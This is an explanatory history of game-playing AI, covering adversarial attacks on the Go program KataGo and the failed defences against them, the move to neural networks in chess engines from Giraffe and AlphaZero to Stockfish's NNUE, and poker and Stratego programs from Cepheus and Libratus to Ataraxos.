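David Wu released KataGo, a free Go program, in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and with enough search it is stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's weights fixed, let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and rewarded the attacker for winning. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

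The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then gradually surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. One conjecture is that the network has learned a method of tracing connected stones that fails when the stones form a loop.

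An earlier attack by the same team had tricked KataGo into passing too soon. The attack won under the scoring rules used for computer Go, but Go players objected that KataGo would have won those games under the rules people use. That objection does not apply to the ring attack, which wins by capturing a large group of stones.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. Wang and colleagues also found that the attack beat other superhuman Go programs it had not been trained against.

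An amateur beats the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur unless the amateur knows the attacker's method. No set of Elo ratings can represent all three results. KataGo is superhuman in the usual sense, against opponents who try to play good Go. The matches and tournaments that established Go programs as superhuman had almost no chance of revealing this weakness, because good players seldom build the positions that expose it. Self-play had also produced too few of these positions for the network to learn from.

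KataGo's developer added those positions to the training data, which was the obvious defence. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when the researchers retrained their attackers against the updated networks. The number of simulations measures how much KataGo searched before each move.

| KataGo network | Simulations per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
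| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The developer added games from the first of these attackers to the training data in February 2024, before the second result. The second attacker found another form of the same weakness, with a larger and more elongated ring, and still won most of its games when its opponent used 16 times as much search. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training made attacks harder to find, but they do not show a steady improvement from one network to the next, because the attackers and the amounts of search were different.

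The researchers tried two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for several rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Both networks still lost to newly trained attackers, which usually used some version of the ring.

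## Neural networks take over computer chess, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, eighteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the strongest chess programs, usually called engines, still judged positions by rules that people had written. The best of them was Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers. It searched with alpha-beta pruning and scored positions with a weighted sum, as Shannon had proposed in 1950. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) divides Stockfish's evaluation function into nine parts, including pawn structure, mobility, king safety and threats to undefended pieces. The best human players already had no realistic chance against a modern engine running on a smartphone.

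Neural networks had fallen behind mainly because they were slow, as NeuroChess had been. KnightCap, a learning program from 1999, easily beat top engines when they could search no deeper than it did, but it was weaker than them under tournament conditions, where they searched deeper.

### Giraffe

Matthew Lai, a master's student at Imperial College London, wanted a network that would learn which features of a chess position mattered. Many earlier networks had one input for each kind of piece on each square, or 12 × 64 = 768 inputs. Lai expected this to make learning hard, because moving a bishop to a nearby square changes as many inputs as moving it across the board, even though the shorter move usually affects the position less. He gave his program, Giraffe, the coordinates of each piece instead, so that similar positions produced similar inputs. These coordinates and other information,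 such as the least valuable attacker and defender of each square, made up the network's 363 inputs.

Giraffe learned with TD-Leaf, a form of temporal-difference learning for programs that search. It started with a simple evaluation function that only counted pieces. Lai took five million positions from computer games, played a random legal move in each to make them more varied, and had Giraffe play 12 moves against itself. Training then adjusted the network to anticipate the later changes in its own scores. As in TD-Gammon, each move of delay reduced the influence of a change by a factor of 0.7. If the score rose by 10 after one move, fell by 30 after four and rose by 50 after seven, the error for the starting position was

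0.7 × 10 − 0.7⁴ × 30 + 0.7⁷ × 50 = 3.9

Training took 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores. On a test of positional judgement, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000. Lai considered its evaluation comparable in quality to those of the top engines, but he deliberately left speed out of the comparison and gave Giraffe up to ten times as long per position in some runs.

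A second network estimated how likely each legal move was to be the best, and Giraffe searched the likelier moves more deeply. The network ranked the best move among its top three, out of about 35 legal moves, 70% of the time. With both networks, Giraffe played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. That put it in the top 2.2% of rated tournament players, but it was still far weaker than Stockfish. Lai later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero.

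### AlphaZero

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaGo Zero's training loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. They made only a few changes for the new program, AlphaZero. Because chess games can be drawn, the network now estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, instead of the chance of winning. They also stopped training on rotated and reflected copies of positions, since pawns move in only one direction.

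AlphaZero's main inputs were grids showing where each kind of piece stood, the layout that Lai had avoided. The network had 4,672 outputs for possible moves, and the program ignored the illegal ones. AlphaZero had no piece values, opening book or endgame tables.

Starting from random weights, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. In test games at one second per move, it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The version that played the match against Stockfish had trained for all nine hours, not the four that Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess*. Google used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate the self-play games, which would have taken a single chip more than five years.

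AlphaZero examined about a thousand times fewer positions per second than Stockfish but, like AlphaGo, made up for this by choosing and judging positions better. Silver and colleagues also suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network better than alpha-beta pruning does, because it averages over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. For example, if Black has four replies that are all really worth 0, and the network values them at +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, alpha-beta assumes that Black will choose the lowest and passes the largest error, −0.3, up the tree. Averaging the four values gives 0.

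### The dispute over the Stockfish matches

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. chess24 later reported that critics accepted the scientific achievement but thought the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment to chess.com, which Pineta copied to a forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected to the fixed minute per move because his team had worked hard to make Stockfish spend extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version was a year old and ran more search threads than anyone had properly tested.

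Other critics pointed to the hash table, the memory where an engine stores results to avoid searching the same position twice. Stockfish had only 1 gigabyte. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish, searching 70 million positions per second and storing 10 bytes for each, would overwrite nearly all of the table every second. But in *AlphaZero Chess test*, fastgm played Stockfish with 16 gigabytes against Stockfish with half a gigabyte, and the version with more memory won by only 51 to 49. Another poster replied that fastgm's machine was older and slower, so it took longer to fill its memory. The small table probably hurt Stockfish, but this test is not evidence that it decided the match.

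In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a new set of matches in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The hash size and thread count for the later match come from the Chess Programming Wiki.

| | 2017 match | Main 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
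| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 100 points | 52 points |

The lead was about half as large under the new conditions, so the critics were right that the first match had probably exaggerated it. But the winning program was still clearly stronger, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

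The main match still used the old version of Stockfish. In separate matches, AlphaZero also beat the newest development version as of January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. In a forum discussion quoted in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), Lai explained that critics would have found fault with any book. The team chose one that Stockfish had generated. AlphaZero also won a match whose games started from 50 opening positions used in the 2016 engine championship, with each side playing both colours.

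Hardware was harder to equalise because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips, which Stockfish could not use, and there is no agreed way to compare them with ordinary processors. The most useful evidence is a match that AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it would presumably also have won on hardware a tenth as fast. But DeepMind did not release the program, so outsiders could not repeat the matches.

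### Leela Chess Zero

Outsiders could test the method by building their own version from the published description of AlphaZero, as the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero did in 2018. Volunteers supplied the computing power because the project did not have the 5,000 Google chips used for AlphaZero. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes the engine's continuous training by a distributed network of contributors.

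Leela played current versions of Stockfish in public tournaments. By the time of Stockfish 16, Leela was the challenger in most of the major finals Stockfish won. Leela's results are the best independent evidence that AlphaZero's method works, although they do not confirm DeepMind's exact scores.

The Leela team later replaced its convolutional networks with transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows one of these networks recognising a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out because the opponent cannot break through. The network found the only drawing move and evaluated the position as a draw. Fortresses are difficult for a conventional search because the stronger side's extra pieces still count as an advantage however far ahead the engine looks.

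### A small network inside Stockfish

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept alpha-beta pruning. The network design is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu introduced it for computer shogi in 2018, and other programmers brought it to Stockfish. Its advantage is that it runs very quickly on an ordinary processor.

A simplified version has 768 inputs, one for each kind of piece on each square, and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. An input is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's weighted sum is therefore the total of its weights for the pieces on the board. With all 32 pieces present, calculating the sums from scratch takes about 32 × 256 = 8,192 additions.

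A typical move changes only two inputs. When White's knight moves from g1 to f3, "white knight on g1" changes from 1 to 0 and "white knight on f3" changes from 0 to 1. The engine keeps the old sums, subtracts the first weight and adds the second. For three of the 256 neurons, with invented weights, this gives:

| Neuron | Old sum | Weight for knight on g1 | Weight for knight on f3 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
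| 1 | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Updating all 256 sums takes 512 additions and subtractions, a sixteenth of the work. A capture changes three inputs, so it takes 768. The engine still has to recalculate the later layers after every move, but they are small. In Stockfish's network the inputs also depend on the king's position, so king moves need more work.

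This suits alpha-beta pruning, because most positions the search visits differ from the previous one by a single move. According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the new version examined over 50 million positions per second. That was about half the speed of the old one, a much smaller slowdown than NeuroChess's hundredfold one.

The network's more accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two tests of the network version against the version with the hand-written evaluation. The network version gained 93 Elo points in 60,000 games at 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 89 points in 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight threads. The margins of error were about 2 points, but both tests used very fast games between two versions of the same engine, so the gain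 against other opponents could differ.

Stockfish at first used both a neural network and its older hand-written evaluation. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change, made on the day the network arrived, that limited the network to positions where the two sides had fairly equal material. In lopsided positions, the faster hand-written rules were good enough. As the networks improved, the hand-written rules became unnecessary. They were about 250 Elo points behind by the time the developers removed them in August 2023, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Some later descriptions are out of date. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, for example, still attributes handcrafted evaluation functions to Stockfish 17.

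At first, the training data for Stockfish's networks still carried human chess knowledge, because the networks learned to predict the results of searches that used the hand-written evaluation. The developers then began to work with the Leela team. For the current version, Stockfish 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions, according to the Stockfish project. Stockfish now learns from a network in the AlphaZero tradition, but its search works much as it did before.

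### Chess without search

AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish all look ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. The DeepMind team took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, work that would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years.

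They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position and the move. It output a probability for each of 128 intervals between 0% and 100%. For example, if it gave a probability of 0.7 to a value near 60% and 0.3 to a value near 70%, the move was worth about 63%. To play, the program ran the network once for every legal move and chose the move with the highest value, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

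The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Lichess blitz ratings are also on a different scale from FIDE ratings, so 2895 does not mean the network is stronger than the best grandmasters.

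The program also used some search during play. In a completely winning position, many moves had nearly the same value, and the network could keep playing such moves without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed with the scores, played Stockfish's top choice among them. This helped the network convert winning positions but probably did little to help it reach them.

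Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among several programs. They tied the tournament ratings to the network's Lichess rating against programs, so only the differences between the tournament ratings are meaningful.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (value network; 400 simulations) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (value network; 400 simulations) | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | – |
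| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per position) | – | 2935 |

A network can evidently learn much of what a search finds, but a search of even 400 simulations raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points. The transformer also depended on a stronger engine to label its training data. Ruoss and colleagues thought it was unlikely to play much better than that engine and too slow for engine tournaments.

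### The strongest engines and the best human players

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rank engines by their games against one another. On 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 77% against Leela. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and version 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 over version 18. These gains come from games between successive versions, so they can't be added directly to the public rating.

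Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating, from 2014, was 2882. Stockfish's rating is 770 points higher, which would give it about 99% of the points in a match if the two rating scales were comparable. People have played too few serious games against current engines to connect the scales, so the size of the lead is uncertain. But engines were already too strong for the best players in 2015, and by the Stockfish project's own measurements, version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016.

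Top players have long used engines to prepare for games, and AlphaZero gave them a different kind of play to study. It rediscovered the 12 most popular human openings, which supports much of what players already believed. It also gave up pieces unusually readily for advantages that appeared only many moves later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied thousands of its games for their book *Game Changer*, and Sadler compared the experience to "discovering the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes him and Kasparov, who was pleased that the program's dynamic style resembled his own.

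Sadler gives an example in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. In one game against Stockfish, AlphaZero prepared to swing a rook along its third rank. The plan included a quiet advance of the a-pawn that none of Sadler's other engines rated highly, and Sadler took some time to see its point. When he checked AlphaZero's continuation, it matched the idea he had worked out. This shows that a strong player can learn to understand such a plan, but it is weaker evidence of a change in human play than the example from backgammon, where experts adopted TD-Gammon's opening move and won tournaments with it.

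## Poker and other games with hidden cards or pieces, 2007 to 2026

AlphaZero and Stockfish both rely on giving each position a single value, which doesn't work in poker. In the earlier example, a player with a king faces a bet of 1 chip into a pot of 2, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. We also assume that if the opponent does not bet, the players compare cards.

Minimax would choose a single reply to the bet, and an opponent who knew that reply could exploit it. If the player always folds, the opponent can bet with either card and win 2 chips every time. If the player always calls, the opponent can stop bluffing and win 3 chips with the ace and nothing with the queen, or 1.5 on average. The player does best by calling at random two times out of three. Bluffing with the queen then wins an average of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 chips, the same as not betting, and the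 opponent's overall average falls to 1.33 chips.

The opponent also has to mix actions, always betting with the ace and betting with the queen one time in three. The opponent then holds the ace in three out of four bets, so calling gains 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 on average, the same as folding. The right number of bluffs depends on how often the opponent bets with the ace, so a program cannot work out how to play the queen separately from the ace.

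These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. If the players keep swapping seats, as they do in poker, it at least breaks even in the long run. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Here, the exploitability is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67 chips for always folding and 0.17 chips for always calling. However, an equilibrium strategy may win less from a weak opponent than a strategy aimed at that opponent's mistakes.

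### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium by tracking its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have won so far by always taking that action instead. In regret matching, the program chooses among the actions with positive total regret, each with a probability proportional to its total. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

In this example of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the first round the program happens to play rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scored 1 more, and scissors would have won and scored 2 more. In the second round the program plays scissors and loses to rock.

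| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The probabilities for a single round can be poor because they are weighted toward actions that would have worked in earlier rounds. But if both players use regret matching, their average strategies over many rounds approach the equilibrium, which is to play each action a third of the time.

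Poker has many decisions in each hand, and the number of complete strategies is enormous. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 decision points but over 10⁸⁶ strategies that fix one action at each of them (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). That is far too many to keep a regret for each strategy.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, solved this problem in 2007. It applies a rule like regret matching separately at each decision point, which covers all the situations that look the same to the player. The program plays both sides. At each decision point, it compares what each action would have earned with the average for its current strategy, and adds the difference to that action's regret. It gives more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's play make likely, as if the player had been trying to reach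 them, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". The regrets at the decision points limit the regret for the whole strategy, so reducing them all brings the average strategy closer to an equilibrium.

### Cepheus and limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear face up during four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of the bets. In the late 1990s, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that nobody was close to solving full-scale poker and that it would probably never be solved. In 2008 the program Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, and in January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the game with the program Cepheus.

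Two-player limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+, a faster form of CFR, and compressed the strategy and regrets from 262 terabytes to under 11. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues report in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that 4,800 processors ran for 68 days, equivalent to nearly 900 years on a single processor.

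Bowling and colleagues used "essentially solved" to mean that a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always using the most damaging counter-strategy. The result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), so the average over 61 million hands varies by 5/√61,000,000 = 0.00064. By the usual statistical standard, the person could not detect an advantage smaller than about 0.001 big blinds per hand.

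The team calculated Cepheus's exploitability directly from its strategy and found that it was below this threshold, so the claim did not depend on a match against people. The solution also proved that the dealer has an advantage, as players already believed. Cepheus uses a huge table of probabilities computed by CFR+ and has no neural network.

### The gaps left by simplified games

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any number of chips, up to the whole stack. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the two-player game has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to store a regret for each. Programs instead solved a simplified game that allowed only a few bet sizes and grouped similar hands together. If the opponent bet $101, for example, the program might treat it as $100.

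This lost too much information. In 2015 a program of this type, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands; players consider 5 a sizable margin. The computer scientists Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling wrote a program that was given the probability of each of its opponent's actions and chose good replies by looking only a little way ahead. It beat four leading programs by more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 75.

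### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that works out its strategy during play. At each turn, the program uses CFR to solve the part of the game just ahead, takes one action and discards the solution. To do this safely, it has to store two lists. One is its own range, which is the probability that it holds each possible hand, given its actions so far. In the king example, an opponent who always bets with the ace and bets a third of the time with the queen has a range of 3/4 ace and 1/4 queen after betting.

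The other list gives an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with each hand they might hold. DeepStack looks for a strategy that keeps every hand within its limit. Without this constraint, it might find a reply that suited its estimate of the opponent's cards but that an opponent could exploit by playing differently.

Solving to the end of the game at every turn would take far too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the rest. The networks take in the shared cards, the pot size and both players' ranges, with the possible hands sorted into 1,000 groups, and output a value for every hand each player could hold.

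The two main networks each had seven hidden layers of 500 neurons and, judging by their layer sizes, about 3.5 million weights. The researchers trained one on 10 million random situations with four shared cards, which they had solved with CFR. They trained the other on a million situations with three shared cards, using the first network to help solve them, and used no human games to train either network.

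Moravčík and colleagues proved that DeepStack's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is the largest error in the value estimates, T is the number of rounds of CFR at each turn, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Running CFR four times as long halves the second term, but only better networks reduce the first. The guarantee assumes that the program considers every possible bet. To act within five seconds on one graphics card, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, so it does not strictly apply. Lisý and Bowling's method failed to find any way to beat DeepStack, though a better method might succeed.

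In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than four standard deviations above zero. The researchers then corrected for luck by using DeepStack's own value estimates to calculate how much each deal had helped or hurt, and subtracting this from the results. The correction barely changed the estimated margin, to 48.6, but reduced the standard deviation by 85%. Reaching the same precision without it would take about 44 times as many hands.

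The result clearly showed that DeepStack was better than this group, but not that it could beat the best players. The participants described themselves as professionals, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands requested. Only the top three finishers earned prizes, and the largest was 5,000 Canadian dollars. As a group, the participants lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand, which suggests that many of them played badly or without much care. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands. It beat ten of them by a statistically significant amount. The other, who did best, lost an estimated 7 big blinds per 100 hands, which could have been luck.

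### Libratus

In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played stronger opponents, four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a statistical significance of 99.98%.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe three parts of Libratus. The first used CFR before the match to solve a simplified game, which produced a "blueprint" strategy. The blueprint was detailed for the first two betting rounds but coarse for the last two, and it sorted the 2.4 billion possible hands in the final round into 1.25 million groups. This version of CFR sampled parts of the game instead of going through all of it. It also often skipped actions that had done very badly, which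 made it about three times as fast.

When play reached the third betting round, or sometimes earlier, Libratus solved the rest of the hand in more detail, without grouping the cards. It solved the rest of the hand again whenever the opponent bet an amount that the simplified game had left out, so it didn't have to treat a $101 bet as $100.

Like DeepStack, Libratus could not safely solve the end of a hand by assuming the opponent had followed the blueprint so far. It therefore gave the opponent an imaginary choice, for any cards they might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount the blueprint predicted for those cards. If playing on was more profitable, the new strategy had a weakness, and the calculation adjusted it. As a result, the finished strategy was about as good as the blueprint or better, whatever cards the opponent held.

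The third part improved the blueprint during the competition. It used the bets the professionals had made to select gaps worth filling, then computed strategies for them. The professionals were also looking for weaknesses, but repeatedly using an unusual bet size could lead the program to compute a better response to that bet size.

None of these parts is a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) wrongly describes Libratus as "neural-network-based", and IBM's history page makes the same mistake about Deep Blue. The table compares the three two-player no-limit matches.

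| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result per 100 hands | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Team of professionals | 80,000 | −9.1 big blinds | No |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +49.2 big blinds | Yes |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four top specialists | 120,000 | +14.7 big blinds | No |

DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus but faced weaker opponents, so the margin does not show that it was the stronger program. DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at this game by a statistically significant margin, but Libratus has the better claim to being superhuman.

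### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Like Libratus, it used regret minimisation and search rather than a neural network.

With more than two players, playing a Nash equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even. The equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by changing strategy alone, so two players who both change can still hurt a third. A game can also have several equilibria, and if players choose their strategies from different ones, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Pluribus therefore succeeded in practice without a theoretical guarantee like the one for two players.

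The Ritz Herald's *Are AI Solvers Breaking the Online Poker Market?* puts its winnings at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands and reports that it ran on a single server with 28 processor cores. Such a margin can be hard to distinguish from luck. Claudico lost by almost twice as much over 80,000 hands, and that loss was not statistically significant without a correction for luck.

### Joining regret minimisation to self-play

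AlphaGo Zero's way of learning from its own search would not work in poker, for a reason that is easier to see in rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent plays each action a third of the time, all three of the program's actions are worth 0, so a search would rate playing rock every time as highly as mixing the three. The opponent could then switch to paper and always win.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which solves this problem by redefining a position to include everything both players can see and the probabilities of the hands each might hold. DeepStack's networks used much the same inputs. ReBeL learns a value network and a policy network for these positions through self-play, and it uses search during both training and play.

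ReBeL provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game where one side wins what the other loses. When nothing is hidden, its probabilities reduce to certainty about a single position, and it becomes similar to AlphaZero, though with a different type of search.

*Student of Games* (2021), published in its final form in 2023, used one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It combined self-play, search and regret minimisation, and played chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best existing Scotland Yard program. Its designers claimed only strong play in chess and Go. They also proved that it would converge to perfect play as its computing power and network capacity increased, but the proof does not guarantee how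 well it plays with realistic amounts of either.

### Poker programs since the human matches

Research after 2019 has mostly compared poker programs with one another. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) points out that matches against people take weeks to produce significant results, and that the annual competition between programs ended in 2018. The last winner was Slumbot, which uses a strategy computed in advance for a simplified version of poker. Its creator put it online in 2021, and researchers have used it as a standard opponent since.

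According to *PokerSkill* (2026), a study of language models playing poker, a newer program from the training company GTO Wizard beats Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1. Libratus beat the four specialists by less, but Slumbot is a much easier test. Lisý and Bowling's method could beat the 2016 version of Slumbot by 402 big blinds per 100 hands, so a large win against Slumbot does not show how close a program is to an equilibrium.

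Professionals now study with similar methods, using programs called solvers that calculate an approximate equilibrium for a given poker situation. The Ritz Herald dates the first widely used solver to 2015. Players can use solvers to check their decisions afterwards, but consulting one during an online hand is cheating. Poker sites look for cheats by comparing thousands of a player's decisions with solver output.

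### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are, but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both are revealed and the weaker one is usually removed.

DeepStack's method would not work for Stratego. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands, so a network can take a probability for every group of hands as its input. This isn't feasible in Stratego because a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Stratego games are also long, so a player may have to keep up a bluff for many moves.

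DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used no search. It learned through self-play, using a method designed to move towards an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its single network as having separate outputs for the value of the position, the initial arrangement of the pieces, which piece to move and where to move it.

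In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who helped write the paper, expected it to do very well at the World Championship. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

The Gravon result had been misleading. By 2022 most strong players had left the site, and its final rankings for that year listed only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses it might repeat from game to game. A rival system's developers made these criticisms, but the championship results support them.

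### Ataraxos

In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues described a much stronger program, Ataraxos, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, in October 2026, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reported.

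Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that chooses moves, both trained by self-play. Self-play is unstable when information is hidden, because a strategy that beats the current opponent may lose to an earlier one, just as scissors beats paper but loses to rock. The researchers therefore penalised the move network for straying too far from random legal moves. They began with a strong penalty and rapid changes to the network, then reduced both as training went on. If they relaxed the penalty too soon, the network improved rapidly but became predictable and stopped learning.

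A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It learned from self-play games, where the identity of every piece is known. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It tries its possible moves against these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 plies with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

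| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs based on random play | 2148 |
| Search free to depart from the move network's probabilities | 1733 |

The last row shows how badly an unrestrained search can perform. It found moves that exploited patterns in how Ataraxos's own network played, but other opponents did not play that way. Keeping the new probabilities close to the old ones prevented this.

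In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos and adapt, but that should have helped him. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. The following month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people at the World Championship.

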